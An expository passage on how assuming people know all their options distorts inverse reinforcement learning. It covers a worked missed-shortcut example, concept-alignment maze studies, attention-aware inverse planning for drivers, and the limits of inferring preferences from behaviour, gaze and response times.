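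The model assumes that the scene stays in view and that objects matter only when something comes near them. It would not work well for a switch in one room that opens a door in another, since nobody bumps into the switch on the way to the door. Chen and colleagues expect people in familiar places to combine looking ahead with what they already know, as when someone crossing their home town thinks of a few landmarks before setting out. Imagining collisions also reveals only the obstacles that a planner has left out, so someone who thinks a notched block is solid would not discover the gap this way.

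## How assuming rational people distorts the inference of their preferences

Someone who does not know about a shortcut and someone who dislikes it both take the long way round. An observer who assumes people know all their options will therefore conclude that anyone who misses the shortcut dislikes it. Many computer systems that infer people's preferences from their behavior rely on this assumption.

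Researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the computer finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most. For many tasks, however, nobody knows how to write the reward down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, give the examples of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with people doing the task and works back to a reward that would make their behaviour the best choice, or nearly the best. In its Bayesian form, the calculation is

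P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

Here ζ is the sequence of situations and actions the observer has seen, and R is a possible reward. P(R) is how plausible R seemed beforehand, and P(ζ | R) is how likely the person would be to act this way if they wanted R. To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer needs a theory of how people act on what they want. The usual one is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. This implies that people mostly choose the best action and make small mistakes more often than large ones.

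The assumption is attractive because it lets the observer predict a person's behaviour from the task and the reward alone, even in new situations. If a road closed, a system that had inferred how a commuter weighs time against hills could plan another route, whereas one that had only copied the commuter's turns could not. Rawat and Rust describe an application to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

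Ho and Griffiths (2021) argue in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that engineers need a theory of human decisions that is accurate and also generalises to new settings. Expected utility theory, in which people choose the option with the highest average value, generalises very well but is false. Since the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists have listed many ways in which people depart from it. These lists are accurate for the situations studied, but it is hard to know which item applies in a new situation. Machine learning can solve some of this problem if there is enough data. A neural network trained on more than 10,000 choices between gambles predicted people's choices better than any existing psychological theory. A model that combined the classic theories predicted them as well as the network did and learned much faster.

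According to Ho and Griffiths, resource rationality may be both general and accurate because it still assumes that people optimise, but applies this assumption to how they use their limited minds. Researchers can still predict behaviour in a new setting, provided they can say which mental resources are scarce. The approach is only as accurate as its account of those limits, so the doubts about whether people find the best construal matter here too.

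### A missed shortcut

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the assumption. A walker takes a route 4 steps longer than a shortcut. Beforehand, the observer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the walker just wants the shorter route, and a 10 per cent chance that the walker dislikes the shortcut enough to make the long route better overall by the equivalent of 4 steps. The walker follows the softmax rule with an inverse temperature of 1, so each step of difference multiplies the odds of choosing the better route by about 2.7.

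If the walker knows both routes and wants the short one, the probability of their taking the long one is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1.8 per cent. If they dislike the shortcut, it is 98.2 per cent. An observer who assumes that the walker knows both routes therefore calculates

P(dislike | long way) = (0.1 × 0.982) / (0.1 × 0.982 + 0.9 × 0.018) ≈ 0.86

Now suppose the walker overlooks the shortcut with probability 0.7, regardless of their preference, and always goes the long way when they overlook it. The probability of going the long way is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.018 for someone who wants the short way, and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.982 for someone who dislikes the shortcut.

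| | Wants the short way | Dislikes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the walk | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of taking the long way, if the walker knows both routes | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Chance of taking the long way, if the walker may overlook the shortcut | 70.5% | 99.5% |
| Probability after the walk, assuming the walker knows both routes | 14% | 86% |
| Probability after the walk, allowing for overlooking | 86% | 14% |

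Even a little inattention changes the conclusion. If the person had a 10 per cent chance of overlooking the shortcut, the probability of dislike would be 48 per cent.

Watching for longer does not necessarily correct the mistake. If the walker goes the long way again the next day, an observer who assumes full knowledge becomes 99.7 per cent sure of the dislike. If the observer allows that the walker may have overlooked the shortcut, the conclusion depends on whether the walker looks afresh each day. If the walker had a new 30 per cent chance of noticing the shortcut every day, ten long walks would raise the probability of dislike to 78 per cent, since someone who wanted the short way would probably have found it by then. But if the walker sticks with their first construal, as many people did in the notch mazes, ten long walks leave it at 13 per cent.

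Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, a paper that Ho co-wrote, studied this kind of inference in mazes with notches. They compare the task to a walk through a city by Alice, who would much rather have coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. In two of the three mazes, the only way to the bakery leads through an unlocked building, represented by a notch. Alice treats all the buildings as solid, so she goes to the bakery once and to the restaurant twice. Standard inverse reinforcement learning concluded, with high confidence, that she preferred the restaurant. Rane and colleagues then inferred the reward and the construal together:

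P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

T̃ is the task as Alice construes it. This calculation gave the right answer because an Alice who prefers the bakery and ignores the notches would make exactly these three trips.

The researchers also showed the trips to 100 people, and 70 per cent correctly inferred the preference for the bakery. In three easier cases, 98 or 99 per cent were right. People's answers correlated with the joint calculation at 0.97 and with the standard one at 0.76, though these figures come from only four cases. The instructions mentioned that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, so the experiment is good evidence that people can allow for an overlooked option when told of the possibility, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

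### Inferring what a driver ignores

Banerjee and colleagues, in their NeurIPS 2025 paper with Ho as senior author, approach the problem from the other side. They assume that the observer knows the rewards, since most drivers want to arrive without crashing, and try to infer the driver's attentional biases. They call this attention-aware inverse planning. The first step is the formula in which a learned bias, such as ignoring ice, affects the choice of construal:

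π_λ(C | s) ∝ exp[VOR(s, C) + H_λ(s, C)]

VOR(s, C) is the value of construal C in situation s, H_λ is the bias, and λ is a set of weights, one for each kind of object. With a weight of −10 for ice, each patch of ice in a construal lowers the construal's score by 10 and makes that construal about 22,000 times less likely, other things being equal.

An observer cannot see which construal the driver has formed. The second step is therefore to add up the possibilities:

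P(ζ | λ) = Σ_C π_λ(C | s₁) Π_t π_C(a_t | s_t)

For each construal, the observer calculates how likely the driver's actions would be under the corresponding plan and multiplies this by the probability that a driver with biases λ would form that construal at the start. The observer then adds up these products, and the best estimate of the biases is the λ that gives the highest total. The walker example used the same kind of sum, with one construal that included the shortcut and one that left it out.

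Banerjee and colleagues first tried the method on a simple grid. The driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses one or two for each move. Hitting a cone takes away 10 points, while hitting a parked car takes away 100 and ends the trip. Driving on ice carries no penalty, but with probability 0.4 the car slips sideways and may hit something. In one scene, the best plan avoids both patches of ice. A driver with an ice weight of −10 crosses the first patch but still avoids the second, because ignoring that one would lose too many points for the bias to outweigh. A driver with a weight of −100 crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

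An observer who knew nothing about attention might suppose from such behaviour that the driver likes ice. To test this explanation, the researchers simulated 100 trips by a driver with an ice weight of −10 and fitted a fully attentive planner to them. This planner had the true rewards plus bonuses for driving on ice, and the researchers adjusted the bonuses, how randomly it acted, and how much it discounted later rewards. The fitted planner steered more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also mostly used the first of two patches of ice between the cones, whereas the original driver had used both about equally often.

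The likely reason is that a bonus changes a planner's rewards but not its predictions. A driver who ignores ice treats both patches as ordinary road. The fitted planner accounts for the chance of slipping and where the car would end up, so a bonus that makes one patch worth the risk may be wrong for the other. A separate bonus for every square and every move could probably copy the driver much more closely, but it would be little more than a record of the trips and wouldn't help predict what the driver would do in a new scene.

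Next, the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and tried to recover the weights from 125 trips by each driver. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but were less accurate for parked cars, the most dangerous objects to overlook. A driver who leaves out a parked car in the way can lose 100 points or more, so even a driver with a weight of −50 for parked cars will usually include it. That driver then steers like one with a weight of −10, and an observer can't tell them apart. Leaving out a cone loses a driver only 10 points, so a negative weight for cones is easier to detect.

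The researchers ran the last test on ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, chosen because the vehicles had to react to one another. To simulate an inattentive driver, they hid vehicles from a neural network that had already learned to drive. The three biases concerned how far another vehicle lay from the driver's line of travel, how far its direction differed from the driver's, and whether it was approaching. The method needed at least 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, to recover the biases of 215 simulated drivers reliably. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers allowed only one vehicle in each construal, so a scene with 15 vehicles required comparing 15 construals instead of 32,768.

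These tests are close to a best case, because Banerjee and colleagues interpreted the simulated drivers with the same theory they had used to create them. The tests show that the method can find such biases if the theory is right, but human drivers may behave differently. The method also assumes the driver's rewards are known, but an observer on a real road may not know whether a driver has overlooked the ice or is in a hurry. Each simulated driver keeps one construal for the whole trip, whereas a person who slips once may well start watching for ice. Until researchers model such changes of construal, the method cannot estimate the cost of switching.

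### Rewards inferred from human behaviour

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) infer both people's rewards and the limits of their foresight from their behaviour. Foresight here means how many steps ahead a person adds up rewards, and it can vary from one situation to the next. In their data, 52 people crossed a simulated road and 47 overtook cars on a simulated highway. Allowing for limited foresight raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55 to 65 per cent for the pedestrians and from 63 to 72 per cent for the drivers.

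The inferred rewards changed much less. They correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, nearly as high as the correlation between repeated runs of either method. So a false assumption about planning can make predictions less accurate without greatly distorting the inferred preferences. The distortion is probably worst when someone overlooks an option they would otherwise have chosen, as in the walker example, and there may be few such options on a road where the cars are in plain view. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee correct rewards. A program that imitated people's actions without using rewards predicted 69 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 79 per cent of the drivers'.

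### Can behaviour alone reveal what people want?

Even perfect predictions would not be enough, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. This policy π is the product of the person's reward R and a planner p, which stands for all the rational and irrational ways in which the person turns wants into actions:

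p(R) = π

Any reward is consistent with the observed policy, given a suitable planner. A walker who doesn't take a shortcut may plan well and dislike the shortcut, or may want the shorter route and overlook it. An observer could even claim that the walker wants everything they avoid and always picks the option they like least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists normally would, does not help identify a person's preferences. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both, so that a person who pursues good things is instead described as wanting bad things and failing to pursue them, makes the description hardly any longer. It is simpler still to say that people want nothing and just happen to act this way, or that they want to do exactly what they do.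 They prove that these absurd explanations are among the simplest, but argue only informally, from the number and variety of human biases, that the true explanation is more complicated.

An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which wants are plausible and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Value-guided construal can supply one, that people simplify a task in ways that serve their aims. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this kind of solution, which relies on resource rationality. They expect resource rationality to be extremely difficult to apply, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

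The objection about evolution is weak against Ho's maze experiments because the researchers set the goal and could test the theory of planning separately. An observer could then apply the theory to people whose goals are unknown. This still assumes that the participants wanted to do what the researchers asked, and that people plan in much the same way outside the laboratory. Both assumptions seem safer than assuming that everyone knows all their options.

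*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids choosing a theory of planning by training a system on examples that pair people's behaviour with the correct rewards. But someone has to know the correct rewards for those examples, so the normative assumptions are now in the labels.

A correct theory of planning may also leave some preferences undetermined. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people whose preference between two future rewards can change as the rewards get closer. Such a person can behave identically under two different reward functions, even though the best plans under each would differ for someone who discounts in the standard way. Inattention can hide preferences too. Alice's trips revealed her preference for the bakery only because, in one of the three mazes, she could reach it without using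 a notch.

### Evidence beyond actions

Knowing how a person reached a decision may help us infer what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but an eye tracker might show whether she was studying the cards or the opponent.

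Gaze carries information about preferences. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 30 people as they chose between pairs of images. From gaze alone, they could predict 68 per cent of the choices, where guessing would get about half right. Ho and Griffiths describe a similar pattern in people choosing snacks, who look longer at the ones they like. They explain this as a good use of attention, since those snacks are the most relevant to the choice. Gaze is therefore harder to use as a separate measure of what people overlook. A walker who never looks towards the shortcut may not know about it, or may have ruled it out long ago.

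Reaction times are similarly ambiguous. People tend to decide slowly when they are nearly indifferent, so the time they take can reveal how strong a preference is. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, used this in an experiment on choices between rewards at different times. They fitted a model to 100 choices by each participant and predicted another 40 with an average error rate of 6 per cent. Including response times improved the predictions and led to higher estimates of the participants' patience than using choices alone. In a maze, however, people may also be slow because they are planning with more details. Adding a useless notch, which should slow only those who consider it, could help distinguish the two explanations.

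An observer can also intervene. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options that sometimes succeed, while an observer sees only the choices. They prove that some biases are impossible to detect in this setting. For example, a user who fails to register half of all successes chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if every option succeeded half as often. But an observer can detect strong enough confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, by making a favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will abandon the option, while the biased user will explain the failures away and keep choosing it. This test cannot expose the user who misses half of all successes, because the favoured option produces no successes to miss.

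A better test of the walker's preference is to point out the shortcut. If they then take it, the probability that they dislike the shortcut falls from 14 per cent to 0.3 per cent. If they still go the long way, the probability rises to about 90 per cent, though that figure is too high if the effort of switching keeps them on the long way.
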